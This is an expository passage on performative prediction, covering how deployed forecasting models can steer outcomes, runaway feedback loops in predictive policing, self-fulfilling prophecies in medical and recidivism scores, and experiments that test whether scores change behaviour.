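A response function R covers one forecast and one outcome. Machine-learning models give different scores to different people, and using them can change people's features as well as their outcomes, as when an applicant pays down a credit card to look safer. Perdomo and colleagues therefore replace R with a distribution map D. For a model with settings θ, D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using that model. They assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever model the deployer used before.

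The usual aim in machine learning is to minimise the average loss, a measure of error such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. When the model affects the data, the relevant average is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, and θ appears twice, because the model makes the forecasts and also helps to produce the cases.

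Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two possible goals for someone deploying a model, performative stability and performative optimality. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself produce.

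The lender that settled at 10% has a stable model but not an optimal one. If a fraction y of borrowers default and the lender forecasts a default risk of ŷ for everyone, the average squared error is y(1 − y) + (y − ŷ)². At 10% this equals 0.09. If the lender instead forecast 0% and charged everyone the lowest rate, 5% would default and the error would be 0.05. The 0% forecast is too low, but its error is smaller because outcomes vary less when fewer borrowers default. Retraining won't move the lender to 0%, because the data it collects at 10% keep supporting a forecast of 10%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

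They use the same idea to split error reduction into two parts. Suppose a deployer now uses model φ and is considering model θ. Then:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the error θ would have on today's data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracketed term is the change in error from moving people to a different distribution. Reducing that term is steering, which means becoming more accurate by changing what people do. For the lender, a forecast of 0% has an error of 0.10 on today's data, up from the present 0.09. Steering then subtracts 0.05 because half of the defaults disappear.

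Steering helps the borrowers in this case only because defaults are rare. Under squared error, outcomes near 0% or 100% are easier to predict than outcomes near 50%, so a deployer may reduce its error by making a common outcome even more common. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics could describe a video platform that shows a football clip more prominently to people it expects to watch it. Suppose the share of football fans who watch is R(ŷ) = 0.6 + 0.2ŷ. The stable forecast is 75%, and 75% of fans watch, with an error of 0.188. The optimal forecast of 83% exaggerates the fans' interest, but it leads 77% to watch, which makes them more predictable and lowers the error to 0.183.

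Whether retraining reaches a stable model at all depends on how strongly the data react. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where the three quantities have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If the model's settings change by some amount, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that amount. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one heap of probability into another.
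- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A steeply curved bowl has a definite lowest point, which doesn't move far when the data shift a little.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the settings change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever this number is below 1. For a single forecast and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition holds when R is less steep than the diagonal. The slopes for the lender and the hospital both have absolute value 1/2, so their errors halved each round.

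With a steeper response, retraining may never reach a correct forecast, even when one exists. Suppose the hospital's follow-up were so effective that R(ŷ) = 0.9 − 1.5ŷ, with zero as the minimum. A forecast of 36% would come true. But if the hospital starts with a forecast of 40% and uses each observed rate as its next forecast, it sees 30%, then 45%, then 22.5%. Its forecasts swing more widely each time until they alternate between 0% and 90%.

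Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions is missing. When the conditions hold and the model affects outcomes only weakly, a stable model is nearly optimal, so a deployer with little influence has little to gain from steering outcomes. They prove that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

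### Reach and competition

Morgenstern already saw that a monopolist's forecast would affect events more than one of several competing forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner developed a measure of this influence with Meena Jagadeesan, called performative power. To calculate it, an investigator lists the changes a firm could make to its algorithm and works out how far each change would move a person's data, on average across the population. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages.

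Suppose the only change the lender can make is to replace its 10% forecast with 0%, which would cut its borrowers' chance of default from 10% to 5%. Its performative power among its own customers is then 5 percentage points. If those customers make up a fifth of all borrowers, and nobody else is affected, its power over the whole market is 1 percentage point. Similarly, a navigation service can fill a road with cars if most drivers follow it, but a service with only a handful of users doesn't affect traffic, wherever it sends them.

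Competition limits a forecast's influence because people with an alternative can turn down the offer based on it. A borrower offered 14% by one bank may find 7% at another, and if she takes it, the first bank's score has no effect on whether she defaults. In a simple economic model, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner found that a monopoly has the most performative power, that outside options reduce it, and that the ability to personalise predictions increases it. Two firms whose services are perfect substitutes have none. They can still learn what people do, but they can't gain by steering them. Economists similarly distinguish sellers who have to take the market price from those who can set it.

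Real loans are not perfect substitutes, and counting lenders can be misleading. If many banks buy the same credit score, its developer may have more performative power than any of the banks.

Performative power measures how much a firm could change people's outcomes, whether or not it does. It doesn't measure harm, since a hospital that prevents readmissions also changes people's outcomes. Investigators can estimate performative power by experiment without needing a complete theory of the market, as researchers have done for online search.

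### Forecasts that begin with "if"

The problem arose because the school's forecast left out what the school would do in response. The school could instead have made two forecasts, that 60% of students would drop out without tutoring and that 40% would drop out with it. Both can be right, whichever option the school chooses.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when this solution succeeds. In their example, a government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. They simplify by assuming that distancing always prevents the outbreak and doing nothing always leads to one. No single forecast can then be right, because a forecast of 90% leads to distancing, which prevents the outbreak, while a forecast of 10% leads the government to do nothing,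 and the outbreak happens.

A conditional forecast gives the expected result of each action: "If the government does nothing, there will be a large outbreak. If it orders distancing, there won't." Suppose this forecast leads the government to order distancing, and there is no large outbreak. The forecast is still correct, because neither half of it depends on which action the government takes. Boeken and colleagues call this kind of target forecast-invariant. In the terms used here, the forecast is neutral once the action is fixed.

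A bank could estimate a loan applicant's chance of default separately at 7% and 14% interest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* suggests this as a possible remedy for the effect of interest rates, but warns that customers may still change their finances in response to the model, which is a harder problem. Conditional forecasts also reduce the resemblance to an order that worries Véliz, because they show the bank how its choice of rate would affect the risk, whereas a single score of 11% takes the expensive loan as given.

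The method works only if the forecast has no other route to the outcome. A frightening forecast of what will happen without distancing could persuade people to stay at home even if the government does nothing, making the outbreak smaller than predicted. The forecaster could make the forecast conditional on people's voluntary behaviour too, but would have to identify and measure it. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only the diagram of causes, and some route from forecast to outcome remains open, a correct forecast is not guaranteed to exist. They acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

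Another difficulty is that only one of the conditions occurs. Once the government has ordered distancing, nobody can observe the outbreak that would have happened without it. Forecasters can exploit this, as Boeken and colleagues show with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. In their example, treatment A succeeds half of the time and treatment B a quarter of the time, and a doctor always picks the treatment with the better forecast. An honest forecaster reports 50% and 25%, the doctor picks A, and the forecaster's average squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the doctor picks B, and the error falls to 0.19 because B's results are easier to predict. The patients do worse, and nobody can test the false forecast for A because no patient receives it.

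One remedy that Boeken and colleagues examine is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. But the forecaster still has to learn what each action does. Their result on estimating correct conditional forecasts from data requires every action to have some chance of being taken, so it doesn't apply to a bank that never lends above its cut-off.

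### Two districts with equal crime

In the models so far, the forecaster sees the true outcome. Police forces mostly see recorded crime, which depends partly on where they patrol. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how much this could distort a forecast in a 2016 simulation of Oakland, California. They used the method behind PredPol, a program in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same area, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks.

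*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation by Lum and Isaac, who trained a predictive policing program on past records of drug crime and used public health data to create an artificial population of likely drug users. As simulated officers added the incidents they found to the records, the program kept sending them back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved well away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

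Ensign and colleagues explained this with an urn model, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If she finds an incident there, the department adds another ball of that colour.

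Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding an incident on any day in either district, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first draw is equally likely to send her to A or B. If she goes to A and finds something, A has two balls to B's one, so her chance of going to A rises to two thirds. Another find in A raises it to three quarters, while B still has one ball because she hasn't been there.

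The split eventually settles at a level that depends on luck in the early days. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. In half of all runs, one district ends up with more than three quarters of the records, although crime is the same in both.

An imbalance that already exists tends to last. Suppose earlier patrols left 30 records for A and 10 for B. On average, the next 400 days go like this:

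| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Records at the start | 30 | 10 |
| Days with a patrol | 300 | 100 |
| Incidents found, at one per ten days | 30 | 10 |
| Records at the end | 60 | 20 |
| Incidents found, divided by the share of patrols | 40 | 40 |

A still looks three times as dangerous as B, and the gap in their records has doubled. The department found three times as much crime in A because it looked there three times as often, but it might take the new figures as confirmation of the old ones.

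The last row of the table gives the correction. A had three quarters of the patrols, so the department divides A's 30 incidents by 0.75 and B's 10 by 0.25. If it adds the corrected figures to the records, the totals for A and B are 70 and 50 after 400 days, and about 430 and 410 after 4,000 days.

Ensign and colleagues achieve the same thing by discarding some records at random. After finding an incident, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is the other district's colour. When A has three quarters of the balls, the department keeps a quarter of the incidents from A and three quarters of those from B. When the researchers filtered PredPol's data in a similar way, without altering the program, its simulated predictions fluctuated around the correct split instead of moving further and further from it.

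Without a correction, even a small real difference in crime leads to an extreme difference in patrols. If the officer's chance of finding an incident is 10% in A and 11% in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets practically all of the patrols. A split in proportion to crime would give it 52%. For the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, a split in proportion to estimated drug use would send 57% of officers to the busier one, but the simulated urn model eventually sent all of them there.

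These runaway results assume that officers discover every recorded incident themselves. Residents also report crimes, and their calls don't depend on where the patrols are. If reports reflected crime equally well in both districts, they would eventually even out the records of two districts with equal crime, and greatly reduce the error in dividing patrols between unequal ones. When reported and discovered incidents count equally, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the district with 11% about 54% of the patrols, close to the correct 52%. For the two Oakland districts, it gives 60% rather than the correct 57%.

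The strength of the loop depends heavily on the kind of crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, while officers on the scene report about 6%. A burglary usually has a victim who will call the police, but drug use, which Lum and Isaac simulated, usually doesn't, so it is close to the worst case for this loop.

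Relying on victims' reports brings a different problem, because people in some places are less willing to call. Suppose both districts have 100 burglaries, but residents report 60 of them in A and 30 in B. Police who allocate patrols in proportion to reports will send twice as many to A, even without feedback. Correcting for where the officers went wouldn't help, since the officers didn't cause the gap.

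Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova tested this in 2021 with simulated crime in Bogotá. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment. Akpinar's team generated artificial crimes to match each district's rate of victimisation, then removed some to match its rate of reporting. Two forecasting models both predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crime. The harm in this case is too few patrols, whereas the urn shows how a district can get too many.

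Police records alone can't show how much crime is missing from them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas, which could help auditors decide where to look. But it cautions that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of missing crime. A district with few reports may have residents who don't trust the police, or it may have little crime.

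The urn model proves that a department can start with two equal districts, record every discovery honestly and still end up with a false picture of crime. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in real cities. That depends on how much crime officers discover themselves, how reporting varies and how strictly the department follows the forecast. It also depends on deterrence, which the model omits by assuming that patrols never reduce crime.

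Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 simulation by Chapman and others in which crime was spread at random, but clear hotspots appeared after 48 days of using PredPol. When Chapman's team removed the feedback from patrols, no hotspots formed. However, the simulated force patrolled only the ten areas with the highest scores, so the hotspots may have come from the shortage of officers rather than the forecasting method.

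Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both methods developed feedback loops. Predictive policing was more accurate and less biased on average over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it could become the more biased method in a longer simulation. In some versions, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland.

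## Why accuracy tests cannot tell prediction from influence

In a simulation, researchers can compare a forecast with the true amount of crime because they set that amount themselves. A hospital, bank or court has only its records. It usually checks a model by comparing the model's scores with later outcomes, and the two can match equally well whether the model only predicted those outcomes or also helped cause them.

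### The radiotherapy case

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers use the hospital's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would help and gives it to those who gain nothing from it.

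To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Ranking accuracy (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When everyone gets treatment, the model correctly ranks 36% of the pairs that match a survivor with a non-survivor, wrongly ranks 16%, and ties on the rest. Under the new rule, it ranks 50% correctly and about 8% wrongly, even though twenty more people die. The ranking improves because the two groups' chances of survival are now further apart.

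Calibration does reveal a problem at first. The model gave patients with fast tumours a 40% chance of survival, and only 20% survived. But the staff can't tell the cause from this gap alone, and they might conclude that patients are arriving sicker than they used to. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the usual advice is to update a model whose performance has changed. If the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the predicted survival for fast tumours drops to 20% and calibration is perfect again. Ranking accuracy is still 0.71, and these patients now look like even worse candidates for radiotherapy. The new records include no patients with fast tumours who received radiotherapy, so the staff can't use them to check whether it would have helped.

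### When rising accuracy means harm

A change in ranking accuracy can still be informative to someone who knows how the hospital treated patients before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and there is one treatment, which the hospital used to give to everyone or to no one. It now gives the treatment only to patients on one side of a cut-off, and the mix of patients stays the same. Their results are as follows:

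| Old policy | New policy | If ranking accuracy rises | If ranking accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

In every row, only one group's treatment changes, and ranking accuracy rises when the two groups' outcomes move apart. In the radiotherapy case, treatment changed only for the patients with the worse prognosis, so a wider gap meant those patients were doing even worse.

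The last row applies to much of preventive medicine. Suppose that 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment, and a drug given to the high-risk group cuts that group's heart attacks to 15. The model's ranking accuracy then falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by this measure might abandon a policy that prevented 15 heart attacks.

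In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reported AUC was above 0.80, but an outside test found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised too many false alarms. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results like this may need to be re-examined, because using a helpful model can make outcomes harder to predict. For example, an alarm that prompts successful early treatment looks the same in the records as a false alarm.

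The table has limits, because real models use many features and few hospitals start from a policy of treating everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer it for working out afterwards whether a model did harm, and advise against relying on it for new models. In their simulations, however, harmful models became more accurate even when the treatment had ordinary effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

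They also prove that if a new policy treats some patients but not others, a model calibrated on the old records will stay calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment therefore has not changed the outcomes it predicts. This result applies to a single unchanged model, so the hospital can't use the good calibration of its retrained model as evidence that the original was harmless.

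A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can still be useful for treatment decisions, although Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude otherwise. If the hospital had treated only the fast tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. The proof also concerns average outcomes within each group, so calibration won't change if a new policy saves five patients and kills five others with the same score.

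### Errors without error signals

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, ask what is wrong with self-fulfilling prophecies in general, apart from the harm that particular ones do. They identify four elements:

- Credibility. Someone treats the prediction as good enough to rely on. The reason may be evidence, but it may also be the developer's reputation or a procedure that requires staff to use the score.
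- Employment. Someone uses the prediction, for example to withhold a treatment or set an interest rate.
- Sensitivity. That use affects the thing predicted, or the way people measure it. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may teach her better, or may only mark her more generously.
- Realisation. The predicted outcome occurs because of how someone used the prediction.

They illustrate the danger with three imaginary police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots. Nobody knows that a software fault has made the forecasts practically random. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the hotspots, where they record extra crime. Captain Rotation changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not how many, and finds no more crime there than elsewhere. Captain Avoidance keeps officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, so they record less crime there. After a month,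 Rotation and Avoidance can see that something is wrong. Deployment sees that her forecasts mostly came true and trusts them more than before.

King and Mertens call such cases "errors without error signals". Growing trust in a deployed model is one kind of feedback loop, and it can continue even if the forecasts stay random. If the developers also retrain the model on her records, the error enters the forecasts themselves, as in the urn model of policing.

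The problem can arise even when everyone understands that the forecast affects the outcome. In another of their examples, doctors withdraw life support from a coma patient because of a poor prognosis, knowing the patient will die. If they do this for 100 patients with the same test result, every prognosis will prove correct, but the doctors will have learned nothing about how many of them might have recovered.

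This account fits yes-or-no predictions better than probabilities. The radiotherapy model produced an error signal when survival fell to 20%, and a bank's score of 8% produces one when 11% of borrowers default. But these errors look like any other miscalibration, and retraining removes them without anyone having to find the cause.

King and Mertens also count a prophecy as self-fulfilling if it brought about an outcome that would have happened anyway. They compare it to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have. Biggs would exclude such a prophecy, because his test is what would have happened if the belief had been different. An experiment that compares outcomes with and without a forecast would also miss it, since the outcome is the same either way.

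One account traces most self-fulfilling prophecies to a "process mistake", which is treating something as independent of one's own actions when it isn't. This makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. A developer can say she was only forecasting default, and a lender can say it was only responding to the forecast. Neither meant to cause a default. When firms separate their data scientists from the managers who use the scores, anyone is less likely to notice the connection between the forecast and the default.

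### Past decisions in the training data

Decisions can affect a model's accuracy even before anyone deploys it. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. Its developers hoped that doctors could safely treat low-risk patients at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had usually given them intensive care, and many had recovered as a result. The score was accurate for patients who got that care, but using it to send patients with asthma home would have been dangerous.

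*Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2024) makes a similar argument about recidivism scores, which estimate the chance that a defendant will commit another crime. A high score may lead a judge to choose prison over probation, and prison may make the defendant more likely to reoffend, for example by cutting him off from his family and making it harder to find work. If he reoffends, the score will count as correct.

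They show how a useless feature could become a good predictor in this way. Suppose that 40% of people reoffend after prison and 20% after probation, whatever their hair colour, but that judges have sent 80% of blue-haired defendants to prison and only 30% of others. Then 36% of blue-haired defendants reoffend, compared with 26% of others. A model that uses hair colour will be well calibrated, and will rank defendants by risk more accurately than it would without hair colour. If judges start imprisoning everyone who scores above 30%, the rates become 40% for blue-haired defendants and 20% for others, and hair colour looks like an even better predictor.

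The numbers are invented, but Khosrowi and van Basshuysen note that standard validation wouldn't expose the problem. They found no risk tool that accounted for it. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, drew heavily on an earlier British score whose developers acknowledged that it ignored any effect of the sentence.

Their remedy is a requirement they call explainability-in-context. Calls for explainable AI usually concern how a model turns its inputs into a score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen also want developers to explain how past sentences shaped the data, how judges use the score, and how the resulting sentences affect later crime. In practice, a tool should make a conditional forecast for each possible sentence. In the example above, it would give every defendant a 40% risk after prison and a 20% risk after probation, regardless of hair colour. Judges would have a duty to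 consider the difference, and defendants could use it to challenge a sentence.

One objection is that courts might give up useful tools because developers can't meet such a high standard. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that they aren't asking for a moratorium. Judges also make informal forecasts, which can be self-fulfilling in the same way and may be harder to trace. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen show that recidivism scores could cause crime, but they don't identify a case in which one did. How often this happens depends on how closely judges follow the scores and on whether detention increases reoffending, a question researchers have studied with natural experiments.

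Forecasts for each possible sentence are also harder to produce than the example suggests. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of heart disease that researchers in New Zealand built from the records of more than 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If a doctor changes only the entry for medication to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%. It falls because doctors prescribe the medication to people who are already at higher risk, for reasons the model only partly captures, so the lower figure is no reason to stop the medication. Judges may similarly imprison people they have good reason to expect to reoffend, so comparing past prisoners with people on probation could exaggerate the harm prison does.

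### Recording scores and treating them as causes

An organisation that wants to separate prediction from influence first has to record the scores it used. Many don't keep them with the outcomes, and a bank that has since replaced its model may be unable to reconstruct what its staff saw. Keeping a log exposes nobody to a different decision. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proposes using such logs to treat the score as a possible cause of the outcome, alongside the person's features. Its authors want to estimate

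M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their score to ŷ. The "do" distinguishes giving people a score from observing those who happened to get it.

Most scores are deterministic, meaning that people with the same features always get the same score. Suppose that a single number x summarizes a borrower's features, the bank's score ŷ equals x, and the true default rate is 0.5x + 0.5ŷ. Among borrowers with x = 10%, the score is always 10% and the default rate is 10%. The records would look the same if the score had no effect, or if it caused every default. To tell these cases apart, the bank would need borrowers with x = 10% and a different score, but adding more borrowers wouldn't provide any because the score always equals x.

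*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that the effect of a prediction can't be recovered from such data without further assumptions. In simulations based on census records, an analysis that included a deterministic score attributed the whole relationship to the score, and its forecasts for a new model were less accurate than if it had left the score out.

There are two ways round this that don't require randomising anyone. One relies on the score being more complicated than the direct link between features and outcome. If the direct effect of x on the default rate is a straight line but the score depends on x², then any curve in the default rate must come from the score. This works only if the analyst is right about the straight line and the two effects add together.

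The other method compares people just above and just below a cut-off. If a bank's interest rate rises from 7% to 14% at a score of 5%, borrowers who score 4.9% and 5.1% are almost identical, so a jump in defaults between them would show the effect of the higher rate. The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off. As Raji and colleagues point out, it measures the effect only there, so it may reveal little about people with much higher scores. At the cut-off for refusing loans, the bank can't compare defaults because the people it refused have no loan to default on, but it could check whether they fall behind on other debts.

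Both methods assume that people don't change their features in response to the model and that one person's score doesn't affect anyone else's outcome.

### Randomising scores, or access to them

Adding random noise to each score solves the problem more directly, because people with the same features then get different scores. In the simulations, a small amount of noise was enough. But the bank would learn only about scores within the range of the noise, and some borrowers would pay more interest because of a random number. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* says that current rules for lenders are an obstacle to adding noise.

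Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that an organisation can run before it deploys a model. Each person gets one of two predictions at random, such as "will default" or "will repay". The organisation acts on them, waits for the outcomes and compares the two groups. Since chance decided who got which prediction, a difference too large to be a coincidence shows that predictions affect outcomes. If the outcome rates in the two groups are a and b, the estimated minimum number of people in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

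N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

For default rates of 8% and 11%, this gives about 730 borrowers per group. A study of that size would miss the effect about half of the time, because the formula puts the expected result exactly on the threshold of significance. To detect the effect four times out of five, the bank would need about 1,500 borrowers per group. For rates of 10% and 11%, even the formula's minimum is about 7,200 per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available.

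Their test assumes that predictions affect everyone in much the same way. If a bad forecast discourages some pupils and spurs on others, the effects may cancel out and the test will detect no effect. A positive result would still be good evidence of influence, but a negative one wouldn't prove that the forecasts have none. The outcomes may also take years to arrive, as with loans.

A random prediction may also not influence people as a real one would. King and Mertens's first element is credibility, and doctors who know that a label came from a coin toss will probably ignore it. If they must follow it, the test measures the effect of the treatment rather than the influence a real score would have on them. Gower-Winter and Krempl's own case study has a related weakness, because it tests the position of items on a page, which isn't a forecast. They lacked data with random predictions, so they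 used data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position had a tiny effect on men's clicks and no detectable effect on women's.

An organisation can avoid inventing scores by randomising who sees the real ones. Raji and colleagues favour randomising either individual cases or decision-makers. If cases are randomised, a judge sees the score for some defendants and not for others. Similar defendants then end up in both groups by chance, even if the score is deterministic. Comparing the groups shows whether scores change decisions and, with enough cases and follow-up, whether they change outcomes. This requires records that link scores, decisions and outcomes, which are often missing. New York City, for example, publishes extensive evaluations of its pretrial release tool, but not how judges' decisions vary with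 its scores.

Raji and colleagues argue that scores can affect outcomes only through decisions. This argument leaves out people who learn their own scores and react to them. A judge who sees some scores may also start to think differently about defendants whose scores she hasn't seen, which would make the scores' effect look smaller than it is.

For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues and van Geloven and colleagues therefore recommend cluster randomised trials, in which whole hospitals or groups of doctors are randomly assigned either to use the model or to carry on as before. Such a trial measures the total effect of introducing the model, provided that the two sets of hospitals don't influence each other. It requires many hospitals, and its result applies to that model as used by those staff, so a retrained version may need a new trial.

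Any of these experiments can hurt the people in it. Suppose the radiotherapy hospital randomised 160 patients with fast tumours, enough to detect the fall in survival from 40% to 20% about four times out of five. It would withhold treatment from 80 of them, and about 16 would die who would otherwise have lived at least six months. That is a strong reason not to run the trial if the hospital would otherwise keep treating everyone. But if it was about to withdraw treatment from all 160 because the model was accurate, there would be about 32 such deaths, and the model would appear from the records to be working well.

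## Controlled experiments with scores and forecasts

Researchers have run several randomised experiments on how scores can affect outcomes in settings with lower stakes than cancer treatment. Most test a single step between score and outcome, such as what people do when they learn their score, or whether borrowers default more often when a lender charges them more.

### People who learn their own score

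Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, recruited 566 people online to play the borrower in an investment game. An investor starts with 10 units, worth ten cents each, and either keeps them or hands them all to the borrower. If the investor hands them over, they triple to 30, and the borrower decides how many to return, with no penalty for keeping them all.

Before the game, the borrowers answered a questionnaire. Most of them then learned that the researchers had used their answers to predict whether they would repay more than 10 units, the amount above which the investor makes a profit. The prediction came from either a machine-learning model or a rule based on human experts' judgments. The researchers also told these borrowers whether the investor had seen the prediction before deciding. Borrowers in a comparison group, who got no prediction, repaid 12.15 units on average.

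Each borrower in the other groups chose two repayments, one for each possible prediction, before finding out which prediction was really hers. The average repayments were as follows:

| Source of the prediction | Investor saw it? | If predicted to repay more than 10 | If predicted to repay 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Model | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
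| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

The clearest effects came from model predictions that the investor had seen. A good prediction raised repayments by about 1.3 units, and a bad one lowered them by about 3. The evidence is weaker for model predictions that the investor hadn't seen.

Bauer and Gill offer two explanations. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. A borrower who learns that she will probably repay little may take a small repayment as normal. The other is that a prediction of low repayment gives people an excuse. If the investor saw the prediction and invested anyway, the borrower can tell herself he didn't expect much back. Borrowers who got no prediction thought the investor expected 12.56 units. When the model predicted low repayment and the investor had seen the prediction, borrowers thought he expected only 5.79.

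The excuse seems to have worked only when the warning came from the model. If the investor had ignored a warning from human experts, borrowers still thought he expected little (6.37 units), but they repaid almost as much as people who got no prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers saw this investor as kinder. Borrowers thought that investors trusted the experts more than the model, so ignoring the experts seemed to show more faith in the borrower. In fact, investors expected the two sources to be about equally accurate.

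The experiment also bears on Véliz's claim that people who act on predictions are obeying them. If borrowers had treated the model or the experts as an authority, those who thought the predictions more accurate should have changed their expectations more. Bauer and Gill found no such pattern. The predictions seem to have worked by changing what borrowers thought the investor expected of them, and such expectations can put pressure on someone without being orders.

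Mistaken predictions had the largest effects, while correct ones had no clear effect. Bauer and Gill used a survey question about returning favours to estimate who would have repaid more than 10 units anyway. When the investor had seen the model's prediction, a mistakenly unfavourable one cut repayments from 13.73 to 9.49 units among people inclined to repay that much. Among the others, a mistakenly favourable one raised repayments from 9.41 to 12.46 units. Because these shifts brought behaviour closer to the predictions, the model's ranking accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.60 without any change to the model. However, the survey question correctly identified who would repay more than 10 units only 63% of the time in the comparison group, so some of the predictions classed as mistaken were probably right.

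The experiment has other weaknesses. Choosing two repayments side by side may have encouraged people to make them different. Bauer (2022) registered a second round of the experiment, *Mirror Mirror on the Wall (Additional data collection)*, which added people only to the groups that received predictions. Comparisons with the group that got none therefore partly involve people who took part at different times. Borrowers also played only once, with a stranger, for about $3, and faced no later consequences for repaying little.

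Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 Americans who had student loans. They sent some of the borrowers messages saying that they could view their FICO score, a widely used credit score. The messages reduced late payments and raised scores, though the average effects were small. A survey also found that people who got the messages were less likely to overestimate their scores, so some of them may have paid more promptly because their score was lower than they expected.

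The experiment doesn't establish that the score was a self-negating prediction, because it compared people who got messages with people who didn't, rather than similar people who saw different scores. Someone with a poor score who starts paying on time makes its forecast less accurate, but someone with an excellent score who becomes even more careful makes its forecast more accurate. To show that the score was self-negating, the experiment would have to show that people with bad scores improved because their scores were bad. A reminder to think about money might have helped them just as much, whatever number they saw.

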